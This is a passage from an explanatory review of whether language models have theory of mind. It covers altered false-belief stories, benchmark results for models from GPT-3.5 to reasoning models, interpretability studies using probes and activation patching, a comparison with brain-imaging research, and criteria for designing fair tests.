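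Ullman then changed the story to say that the bag is made of transparent plastic and that you can see what is inside. Sam can see the popcorn, so she should believe the bag contains popcorn despite the label. GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 95 per cent to "chocolate" and 0 to "popcorn".

In another version the bag is opaque again, but a friend has told Sam that it contains popcorn and to ignore the label. The story says that Sam believes her friend, so she should expect popcorn even after reading the label. GPT-3.5 instead gave "chocolate" a probability of 97 per cent and "popcorn" 2 per cent.

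Both wrong answers would have been right in the original story, as one would expect from a model following a template. Ullman found the same kind of error with six other changes, four of them to Kosinski's story in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box.

| Change | What the character should think | Wrong answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam cannot read | She cannot tell what is in the bag | Chocolate | 98% |
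| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate | 87% |
| The basket is now a glass chest and the box is clear plastic | The cat is in the box | Chest | 94% |
| The cat sits *on* the basket and then *on* the box, and John looks around | The cat is on the box | Basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | The cat is in the box | Basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in the box | Basket | 99% |

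The last error resembles the one that OLMo 2 made about Marta, who had moved the wine herself.

The altered cat stories are somewhat ambiguous. They all keep the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which is misleading in the version where Mark has phoned him. The story with the glass chest doesn't mention John looking at it, but Ullman reports that GPT-3.5 still made the error when he added that John looked carefully around the room.

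GPT-3.5 also did better on one question about the transparent bag. It favoured popcorn by 58 per cent to 36 when completing a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. Ullman had first reported an error here too, then traced it to an extra space he had typed before one of the sentences, which led the model to favour chocolate. A model whose answer depends on a stray space is not reliably using what Sam can see, but one wrong answer is also weak evidence of how it usually answers.

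Ullman thinks a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. He concluded that GPT-3.5 had probably not learned anything like theory of mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* objects that this treats the ability as all or nothing, when people have it to different degrees.

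Ullman's argument works well against the claim that GPT-3.5 could track beliefs in general, but it is weaker support for the claim that the model had learned only a template. A child who can multiply two-digit numbers but not three-digit numbers has still learned something about multiplication, and a researcher would have to look at which problems she gets wrong to find out what.

### Searching for stories that models get wrong

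Ullman tried a handful of stories on one model. Natalie Shapira and colleagues then applied his changes systematically in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that in 2023 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right 18.8 per cent of the time on stories with a transparent container, where guessing between the two foods would have given 50 per cent. GPT-4's large advantage over GPT-3.5 on Kosinski's ordinary stories did not carry over to these.

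In 2024 Melanie Sclar and colleagues built ExploreToM, a program that assembles stories from a fixed set of possible events and searches for combinations that are difficult for a model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did badly on ExploreToM's stories.

A low score on these stories does not measure how often a model fails on ordinary ones, because the search selects stories that are hard for the model. Even a good model would score low on a test built this way. The search does show that hard stories exist and that a program can find them.

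A wrong answer to a complicated story is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lost track of the objects before it had to consider anyone's beliefs. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes giving the model a verified record of where things are in the scene. If the model still answers wrongly, the error is better evidence that it has trouble reasoning about beliefs. The record serves the same purpose as asking a child where the marble is now, except that the researcher supplies the answer instead of checking whether the child knows it.

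People find some of the altered stories hard too. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* tested 757 people on Ullman's kinds of change, and they failed half of them. GPT models also did poorly. The results could not show whether people and models had stuck to the familiar script or had overlooked a physical fact, such as glass being transparent.

Nobody would conclude that these adults lack theory of mind, so a wrong answer to an altered story doesn't by itself show that a model lacks it. But people and models may fail for different reasons. Someone who skims the story may miss the word "transparent" and answer correctly after a second reading, whereas a model that relies on a template may make the same mistake however plainly the story is written. One way to distinguish these causes is to make the story plainer and see whether the mistake persists.

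### Seeing what is in the container

Pi and colleagues did this with the transparent container. In their stories, a transparent container of ice cream is labelled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted to have found the container, and the model has to say what she loves eating. The right answer is ice cream, because she can see it. They added one fact at a time to find out which step the models were missing. They used 14 stories and asked each model about every version 20 times.

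| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what *it says* | Not tested | 27% |
| She looks and *visualises* what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

The versions are from 2023. The last two rows check whether GPT-4 improved just because the story had an extra sentence or mentioned Anna's mind. These changes helped a little, but much less than saying that she recognised what was inside.

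Pi and colleagues conclude that the models often fail because they miss the common-sense inference that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what it holds. Once it had that fact, GPT-4 could apparently work out the rest, so it was not simply matching the story to a template, since a model that always followed the label would still have answered "jam".

*Understanding Large Language Models* goes further and attributes the errors to language models never having seen a transparent bag. The results do not support this explanation very well. GPT-4's score did not change when the story said that anyone could see inside the container, which is the physical fact such a model might lack. A statement about Anna did help, but working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of understanding beliefs. Similarly, a child who could answer only after being told that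 Sally did not know about the move would be getting help with the main difficulty of the test.

The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could use explicit information about what Anna knew but often failed to infer it from her situation, which only partly excuses the error.

### Ten changes and six models

In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) made a larger set of altered stories by writing seven basic false-belief stories and changing each in up to ten ways, five of them Ullman's and five new. In one of the new stories, Esther receives a closed gift box that contains liquorice. She has told her parents that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she enjoys, and their card says they are sure she will like the present. She should therefore falsely believe that the box contains truffles, because of what she knows about her parents rather than because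 of a label.

The researchers tested six open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Each model answered once directly and once after writing down, sentence by sentence, what the character believed. The table gives the average score of the six models on some of the stories.

| Story | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67% | 90% |
| Unrelated details added | 67% | 79% |
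| A known trickster gives information | 36% | 61% |
| Transparent container | 39% | 44% |
| Object *on* the container instead of *in* it | 33% | 24% |
| Character cannot understand the label | 35% | 27% |
| Object changes by itself | 56% | 44% |
| Belief inferred from someone's feelings, as with the gift box | 38% | 26% |

Adding unrelated details made no difference to the direct answers. When the models wrote out their steps, it lowered the score from 90 to 79 per cent, the smallest drop from any change in the table. The models had more trouble when the change affected how the character formed a belief, so the stories' different appearance alone does not explain the failures. These percentages are rough, because each model seems to have answered only about 8 to 14 questions of each kind.

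Writing out reasoning steps helped most when the model had to keep a simple record, and sometimes made its answers worse. Nickel and colleagues suggest that an early detail, such as the character being unable to read, has less influence once the model has written several steps after it. Some models also got worse at saying where the object really was, which requires no reasoning about belief. But when the steps were right, the final answer tended to be right too, so the models' answers seem to have depended on the steps.

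The study has no human scores for the new stories. Nickel and colleagues also excluded models trained to reason before answering, because they could not control the form of the reasoning, so the study covers an older kind of model, although it appeared in February 2026.

### Models that reason before they answer

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested that newer kind. Developers train these models by rewarding right answers to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics, and the models learn to write out long chains of reasoning first. All of them passed the ordinary Sally story. Because Ullman's stories were public and might have been in the training data, the researchers wrote new ones with the same changes.

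The next table averages their results. The first column of scores covers ten questions about five changes: a see-through shoebox, a driver who cannot read a road sign, a friend's tip, a label the character wrote himself and a phone call. The second covers four questions about two changes: transparent containers in a transfer story and an object placed on its container instead of in it.

| Model | First five changes | Last two changes |
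|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, reasoning switched off | 70% | 0% |

Claude did better with reasoning than without it, and all the models did much better on most of the changes than GPT-3.5 had in 2023. However, the researchers used only one new story for each change, and they gave half marks to a model that corrected itself when asked to explain its answer.

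de Haan and colleagues interpret the improvement cautiously. They think that training in reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and does not give them a new way of reasoning about minds. In support, they cite research suggesting that such training mostly helps a model find solutions within the reach of the model it started from. If so, the older models' errors were partly a matter of unreliability, and Ullman's failures underestimated what those models could do. The authors also accept that familiarity with the Sally story may explain the perfect scores on it.

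The last two changes are harder to interpret. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should see it there. Claude's reasoning classified this as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. It looks very much as if Claude applied a template, but de Haan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model would have to picture the scene to notice that the flower is in plain view.

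The wording of the story may also have caused the errors. In Ullman's version, John looked around the room, but here we are told only that Adu comes in and does not know what happened. One could reasonably answer that he thinks the flower is on the chest until he looks. The story about the see-through shoebox, which the reasoning models handled well, stated that you can see what is inside. A fairer test of the flower story would add that Adu looks at the suitcase.

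#### Expecting a mistake every time

De Haan and colleagues also reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and others published in 2025. The results come from a reworded version of ToMi, a large set of stories modelled on the Sally test, and are reported separately for false-belief and true-belief questions. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
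|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's score on false-belief questions rose from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent, but its score on true-belief questions fell by the same amount, so its average did not change. The extra reasoning seems to have made it attribute a false belief whether or not there was one. Five-year-olds show a similar pattern, and in both cases the cause could be a shortcut or a suspicion that nobody would ask such an obvious question. More effort does not always have this effect, since o1 improved on true beliefs and hardly changed on false ones.

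#### Perception as a separate difficulty

The trouble with glass boxes and visible flowers may be part of a wider weakness. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task, each with four possible answers. The newest models, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max from late 2025, averaged over 80 per cent. Many questions of the types used in earlier tests had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. But on tasks about what another person perceives, the median score was about 20 per cent, slightly worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

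Tong and colleagues may have underestimated some of the models, which had to reply with a letter and no written reasoning. Still, a model could plausibly be good at following a stated belief and bad at working out a belief from what a character can see. None of the experiments described here included the stronger models of late 2026, which may handle these stories differently.

### One problem in two settings

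Researchers can also look for shortcuts without changing a familiar story. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o two problems with the same logic but different subjects. They also checked whether its answers were consistent with each other, which does not require them to match human answers. They ran the tests in November 2024 on the May 2024 version of the model.

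In the first problem, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers tell GPT-4o what each container holds, what Jason thinks each holds and which fruit he likes, and ask it to predict which one he will open. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes. The researchers used all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and likes. In eight out of nine of these, Jason is wrong about at least one container, so a model that went by the real contents would often predict wrongly.

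The second problem replaces the containers with two films, one starting in five minutes and the other in 90. Each lasts two hours, so the character can see only one. The genres, action and romance, replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. Anyone who solves both problems by combining the character's beliefs and desires with the walk or wait required should give matching answers.

In both settings, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a simple model of human reasoning that used all three. But the agreement was weaker for the films, and the correlation between its predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. The paper's summary says that GPT-4o fails the second task, which is a little strong, since its predictions there were still closest to the model of human reasoning. The walk and the wait may also not be equivalent, because someone who would happily walk 50 steps for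 an apple might not wait an hour and a half for a romance.

The consistency check avoids this difficulty because it compares GPT-4o's answers within a single setting. Suppose Jason likes apples, dislikes oranges and walks to the basket. The researchers ask GPT-4o what he believes, and it might answer that he thinks the box contains only oranges. They then look at what it predicts someone with that belief and those tastes will do. If it predicts that such a person will open the box, its explanation of Jason's action is inconsistent with its prediction.

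GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect consistency the researchers expected in both settings, even under a lenient rule that accepted any belief or desire from which it would predict the action. A person who misunderstood how people choose fruit could still pass if they misunderstood it the same way each time. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o could make sensible predictions about people without a single, general model of how beliefs and desires lead to action. They tested only GPT-4o, and expected other AI models to do similarly.

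## What happens inside a model that passes

Two models can answer every question about Sally correctly but reach their answers in different ways. One might infer what she knows, while the other follows a template from similar stories. Altering the story can tell them apart only if a researcher thinks of a change that makes their answers differ. Researchers can also examine the steps between question and answer in an open model, because they can read and change every number it computes, a level of access they don't have to the brain of a child or an ape.

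### Attention heads and activation patching

A language model represents each token of its text as a long list of numbers. A series of layers then adds information to these lists. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final token to score every token that could come next.

Within each layer, parts called attention heads move information between tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight and copies forward a blend of the tokens' information, mostly from those with the most weight. At the end of the Sally story, for example, a head might give most of the weight to "basket" and copy that word forward so the model can answer with it.

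To find out which heads affect the answer, researchers use activation patching, or copying the output of one part of the model from one run into another. They run the model on the false-belief story and save one head's output. Then they run it on the true-belief story, replace that head's output with the saved one, and let the rest of the calculation continue. If the model's answer shifts from "box" towards "basket", that head affects the answer.

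This doesn't reveal what the head contributed, which may have been the word "basket" or the information that Sally missed the move. To find out, researchers need pairs of stories for which the two possibilities predict different answers.

### Decoding a belief from a model's activity

Some earlier studies used a simpler tool, the linear probe. A probe multiplies each number in a head's output by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a prediction. Researchers choose the weights that give the best predictions on a set of examples, then test the probe on new ones.

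In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. A statement follows, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." For each attention head, the researchers trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would think so.

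Probes on many heads predicted the truth well. Probes on most heads were useless for predicting what Noor thought, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Detecting a word is not enough to do this, because Noor's view depends on which milk the statement names and whether she saw the swap, and neither fact helps alone. A linear probe cannot combine two separate facts in this way, so the model must have done some of the combining itself. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can also read a character's belief from many heads in a model that handles video.

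However, a model can compute something without using it. Mistral-7B answered only 33 per cent of two-option false-belief questions correctly, although a probe could usually decode the character's belief from the model's internal activity.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether these signals affect the answers by pushing the heads' outputs in chosen directions. Pushing them towards "Noor thinks this is true" left accuracy on false-belief questions almost unchanged, at 30 per cent. Pushing them towards "Noor thinks this is true and it is false" raised it to 66 per cent but lowered true-belief accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised false-belief accuracy from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. The push seems to have made DeepSeek give false-belief answers more often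 in general, without making it better at distinguishing when they are correct.

### Looking up who filled which cup

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) list four criteria that others have proposed for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They applied patching to three open models, mainly Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters, to study how the models use such information.

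In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues found that the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the markers for Carla and the cup. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention heads match their markers to the stored ones and retrieve the marker "second drink". A further lookup uses this marker to fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these steps a lookback.

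The researchers tested this with another story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the model's state at the final token of this story into its run on the original one. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the state already contained the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. That result makes sense only if the copied state represented "the first drink", since the first drink in the original story is beer.

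If a story also says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses that sentence to give Bob access to what Carla knows. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of the sentence with one from a story where one character could see the other, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the markers changed the answers in the predicted way. But nobody in these stories moves or replaces anything, so a character who cannot see the other is ignorant rather than mistaken. The text also states who can see whom, whereas people have to work this out for themselves in the Sally story. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, which includes Noor's false belief about the milk. They analysed only stories that the model answered correctly, so the lookbacks explain only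 its correct answers.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) asked whether a model handles false beliefs with mechanisms specific to reasoning about minds. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads (40 in each of 48 layers). They gave it three kinds of problem with the same structure.

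| Problem | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Where will Alice look for the food truck? | She leaves before Bob moves it | She sees Bob move it, then leaves |
| Where does the photograph show the truck? | Someone takes it before the move | Someone takes it after the move |
| What is in list `b` after list `a` changes? | `b = a.copy()` | `b = a` |

The last row is Python code. `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list, which stays the same when `a` changes. `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so any change to `a` also appears in `b`. Psychologists devised the photograph problem for children, and neither it nor the code requires reasoning about minds.

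The researchers wanted to separate heads that carry the answer from heads that carry the information that something is out of date, which they call divergence. They used three kinds of pair:

- **Only divergence changes.** In one story, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses it. In the other, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and she sees it. She will look on Elm Avenue both times.
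- **Only the answer changes.** Alice misses the move in both stories, but the streets are exchanged.
- **Both change.** The truck makes the same move in both stories, but Alice misses it in one and sees it in the other.

Suppose we patch a head's output from the first story in the first pair into the second story. If the head carries the words "Elm Avenue", the model's answer should not change. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the answer should shift towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old place in the second story. As with the beer, that answer is wrong for both stories, so the head cannot supply it directly.

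The researchers measured each shift in logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities:

effect of a head = (score of predicted answer − score of original answer) after patching − the same difference before patching

An increase of one logit multiplies the odds of the predicted answer over the original one by about 2.7.

#### Two groups of heads

The heads that signalled divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that fetched the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two groups overlapped only slightly, and across all 1,920 heads the effects in the first two kinds of pair had a correlation of 0.21.

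When both divergence and the answer changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in pairs where only one of the two changed. The correlation between that sum and the measured effect was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for divergence alone and 0.72 for the answer alone. In a second model, Gemma-2-27B, the correlation for the sum was 0.99. The models therefore seem to use two steps whose effects roughly add.

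The heads that signalled divergence were also much the same in all three problems. Their effects correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and Python code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. The belief problem was closer to the code problem than to the photograph problem, which is surprising because the belief and photograph problems share characters, places and ordinary English.

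The same heads could show similar patterns even if they did different things in each problem. To test this, Sahin and colleagues took 22 of the heads that signal divergence in the belief stories and measured how their outputs differed between out-of-date and up-to-date cases, separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They then pushed the heads in the direction of each difference during a new problem.

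On belief stories, the direction taken from photographs shifted the model towards the other answer by 23.2 logits relative to a random push of the same size. Measured the same way, the direction taken from belief stories shifted it by 20.9 logits and the one taken from code by 15.6. Shuffling the directions among the 22 heads removed nearly all of the effect.

| Problem on which they tested the push | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
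|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the problem's own direction. Directions transferred well to belief stories but less well in the lower rows, where a direction from code had under a quarter of the full effect on photographs. The three problems share a signal, but each also seems to involve something specific to it.

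#### How the signal reaches the answer

Sahin and colleagues think that the divergence signal works as a pointer that determines whether the later heads fetch the old value or the current one. This would fit well with the lookbacks, which could then find the right word. To test the idea, they changed the signal just before the later heads and measured where those heads attended. Attention moved from the truck's current place to its old one in true-belief stories, and the other way in false-belief stories.

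The answers changed less than the attention did. The model switched to the old place in 31 per cent of true-belief stories, but to the current place in only 5 per cent of false-belief stories, even though the later heads now gave the current place more weight. Undoing the change to what these heads were searching for reversed 58 per cent of the model's shift in preference in true-belief stories and 21 per cent in false-belief ones. The signal must therefore also reach the answer by other routes, which nobody has yet traced.

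### More than recall, but not specific to minds

The attention heads that produce the model's answers to Sally stories are also heavily involved when it handles Python lists. This overlap would be unexpected if the model were only recalling Sally stories, so recall is a poor explanation of these results. Sahin and colleagues point out that the model could still be using a template, but it would have to be abstract enough to cover a food truck, a photograph and a line of code.

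A simpler possibility is that the heads signal the order in which the text mentions things. In these stories, the false-belief answer is always the first place mentioned and the true-belief answer the second, so heads that only signalled "first place" would give the same results as heads that tracked divergence. Position is easier to control in code. When the researchers put the right answer at exactly the same point in both programs, patching still had 89 to 99 per cent of its usual effect, so absolute position can't explain the result. But a copied list still holds the older of two values and an updated list holds the newer, so the heads may carry something like "use the older value".

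A model that tracks beliefs could well need such a signal, but so could one that follows the rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it. To use the signal correctly, either model must first work out that Alice's information is out of date. The patching experiments measured heads at the end of the prompt, after the model had done most of this work, so they do not show how it did it. Something besides sight probably matters too, because in one set of stories Jennifer learns of her friend's new hair colour by phone. Even so, a rule about what people last saw or heard would cover every story in the study.

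The signal may also fail to identify whose belief is out of date. The question in each story is about the only person who could be mistaken, so a general signal that something has changed would be enough to answer correctly. Relying on such a signal could produce the kind of error OLMo 2 made about Marta. Sahin and colleagues propose testing stories with two people's beliefs, or with at least three possible places. They found no circuits specific to belief, but they stress that this does not show the model lacks them.

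### The same comparison in the human brain

Neuroscientists have used photographs in much the same way, to look for a part of the human brain specific to reasoning about minds. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, scanned adults while they read short stories. In one, John tells Emily that his Ford is a Porsche, and she believes him. In another, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and then the wind blows the apple to the ground.

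The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the activity of neurons. In seven people, the researchers had already located the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Its signal rose by 1.6 per cent for false beliefs and 0.7 per cent for photographs. It responded no more to descriptions of people's looks than to descriptions of objects, so the presence of a person does not explain the result. Later research has concentrated on the right side of the brain.

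The finding is solid, but researchers disagree about its cause. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* found the difference in brain activation between belief and photograph stories in 462 adults without autism, and a largely overlapping pattern in autistic adults.

Photograph stories may simply be harder than belief stories. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, gave both kinds to 15 adults, who read the photograph stories more slowly and made more mistakes about what the photographs showed. People with better working memory made fewer of those mistakes. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction falls when working memory is under load, so the difference could come from lower activity during photograph stories rather than from a mechanism specific to beliefs.

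The region also responds to events that have nothing to do with minds. Mitchell (2008), in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, had 20 people watch for an asterisk after an arrow pointed to where it would probably appear. The region that responded more to beliefs than to photographs also responded more when the arrow had pointed the wrong way. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, repeated the comparison at higher resolution. They found neighbouring areas for beliefs and attention that hardly overlapped, with centres 6 to 10 millimetres apart. This is a good reply to Mitchell, although they could locate the attention area in only 12 of their 21 participants. It does not address the objection about working memory.

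A photograph may also be the wrong comparison, since it correctly shows how things were when it was taken. Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, recommend a misleading sign instead, because it is wrong about how things are now. They report that children's success with false signs is strongly associated with success with false beliefs. However, Scholz and colleagues cite evidence that the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false signs or maps.

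Studying brain damage is closer to patching, because it shows what happens when part of the system stops working. In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007) tested 11 patients using videos that required no language. A woman sees which of two boxes holds an object and leaves, and a man swaps the boxes. When she returns, she marks the wrong box, and the patient has to find the object. In a second version, a photograph taken before the swap replaces her clue.

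Each patient either passed both the belief and photograph versions or failed both. Three of them had damage to the left temporoparietal junction and had seemed to have a fairly specific problem with beliefs. The results suggest that people use some of the same processes for both tasks, but they provide little evidence about the right side, where the case for specialisation is strongest.

The claim that people have a special mechanism for beliefs and language models have a general one is therefore too simple. The methods also differ, since a brain scan compares how active a region is, while patching measures whether a head changes the answer. A region could respond more strongly to beliefs than to photographs and still do the same job for both.

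### Whether belief tracking needs its own machinery

The definition of theory of mind doesn't require a separate mechanism. A model whose answers change whenever a character's belief changes is tracking that belief, even if the same attention heads also track Python lists. Saxe (2006) notes in *The neuroscience of theory of mind* that a specialized mechanism could never be enough by itself, because anyone who takes a false-belief test also needs language and memory. On this view, the dispute is over whether people need a specialized mechanism as well.

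We have reason to expect a general mechanism to fail in some cases, because beliefs can change while a photograph stays the same. Alice may change her mind when Bob phones her, when she notices tyre marks or when someone lies to her. Her actions also depend on what she wants as well as what she believes. A mechanism that registers whether a copy is out of date can handle the standard story without tracking any of this. Sahin and colleagues have not tested stories with several updates, such as one in which a character sees an object move and later hears, wrongly, that it is still in the old place. If the same heads gave the right signal in such stories, it would be much harder to argue that tracking beliefs needs a separate mechanism.

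## When a pass by an AI system counts as evidence

Researchers have traced how a few open models answer questions about a few kinds of story. For most other systems, including the strongest commercial ones, outsiders can examine only the answers. A right answer is good evidence that a system tracks beliefs only if a system that doesn't track them would probably have got it wrong.

### How much a pass should change our minds

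We can put numbers on this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Suppose that a system either tracks beliefs or relies on shortcuts, and that before the test we think the two equally likely. The odds of belief tracking are then 1 to 1, and a pass changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before × (share of belief trackers that pass / share of shortcut users that pass)

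This example assumes that, before the test, a system is equally likely to track beliefs or use a shortcut. If 90 per cent of belief trackers and 80 per cent of shortcut users pass, a pass raises the probability that the system tracks beliefs from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent. If only 5 per cent of shortcut users pass, the probability rises to about 95 per cent.

| Belief trackers that pass | Shortcut users that pass | Probability of belief tracking after a pass | After a failure |
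|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

All these figures are invented. Researchers can reasonably estimate how often a belief tracker would pass by giving the test to adults, but nobody knows how often a shortcut user would, because that depends on what the system learned in training. Someone who thinks a shortcut user's pass rate is equally likely to be 5 or 80 per cent should use the average, 42.5 per cent, and a pass then leaves a 68 per cent probability that the system tracks beliefs. The result also depends on the starting probability. For a sceptic who starts at 10 per cent, a pass raises the probability to 67 per cent on the stricter test and 11 per cent on the weaker one.

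Passing many weak tests would add up to strong evidence if the tests were independent. Twenty independent passes on the weaker test would raise the probability from 50 to 91 per cent. But a shortcut that works on one Sally story will usually work on the next, so the later passes add very little. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) therefore recommends tests that differ in both content and format.

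Researchers can measure part of the shortcut rate. Ivanova gives the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test of everyday knowledge. In one item, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, and the system has to say what is too small. In the matching item, "it" is too large. By 2020, language models got more than 90 per cent of such items right. Other researchers then deleted the first half of each sentence, so that nobody could work out the answer by understanding it. The models still did better than chance, so some of the remaining words must have contained clues to the answer.

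The same check would work for belief stories. A researcher could delete every clue to whether Sally saw the move and count how often the system is still right. If half the stories involve a true belief and half a false one, it should be right half the time. A higher score would reveal a shortcut, but a score of 50 per cent would not rule out shortcuts that use the deleted clues.

### Seven conditions

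| Condition | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The stories are new, and someone has checked the training data for them | The system passes by recalling a published answer |
| Each story has matched true-belief and ignorance versions, and versions with the places swapped | It passes by naming the first place or a favourite place, or by assuming that anyone who was away is wrong |
| There are more than two possible answers | It passes by ruling out the object's real place |
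| Characters learn things in other ways than by seeing them | It passes by naming the place where the character last saw the object |
| Several questions concern the same belief, and the answers have to agree | It passes because it has learned how to respond to one form of question |
| People take the same test | Researchers blame the system for a confusing story |
| The system also answers questions about the story that do not involve belief | It fails because it lost track of the story |

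New stories may stop being new once researchers send them to a commercial model, because the company may use the ones the model gets wrong to train the next version. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, call this "training away". They compare it to a multiplication program that looks up every answer in a table and adds an entry whenever it fails, which raises its score without teaching it to multiply.

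Hu and colleagues do not estimate how often companies do this, and outsiders would struggle to find out. They recommend open models, since a downloaded copy stays the same. Ivanova agrees that basic research should use open models, but expects people to keep testing closed ones, which are often the most capable and the most widely used. Results from closed models are useful for judging a product, though they may not hold for its next version.

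Swapping the two locations in a story can expose a system that relies on where objects are usually kept, as well as one that prefers a particular word. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A system could answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. If the fork starts in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, the same habit produces the wrong answer.

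In the ignorance version, the character has never known where the object is, so no single place is the right answer. A system that understands this should say that the character could look anywhere, or spread its answers across the places when researchers ask many times. If it consistently avoids the real place, it is assuming that someone who doesn't know where the object is will look in the wrong place. The test needs a third place for the same reason that the three-cupboard stories for children do.

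Researchers also have to balance the correct answers so that a system can't score well by always giving the same one. In the fruit problem that Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the correct answer in 85 per cent of cases is that Jason will open the nearby box. A system that always said "box" would score 85 per cent without taking his beliefs into account. The researchers dealt with this by checking that GPT-4o's predictions fitted a model of human reasoning better than they fitted a rule of always choosing the box.

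In a test story, Sally might learn where her marble is from a phone call, a note or the sound of a lid closing. In some stories she should miss the message, for example because her friend whispers too quietly, or be misled because the caller is lying. Otherwise a system could pass by assuming that Sally knows where the marble is after any message.

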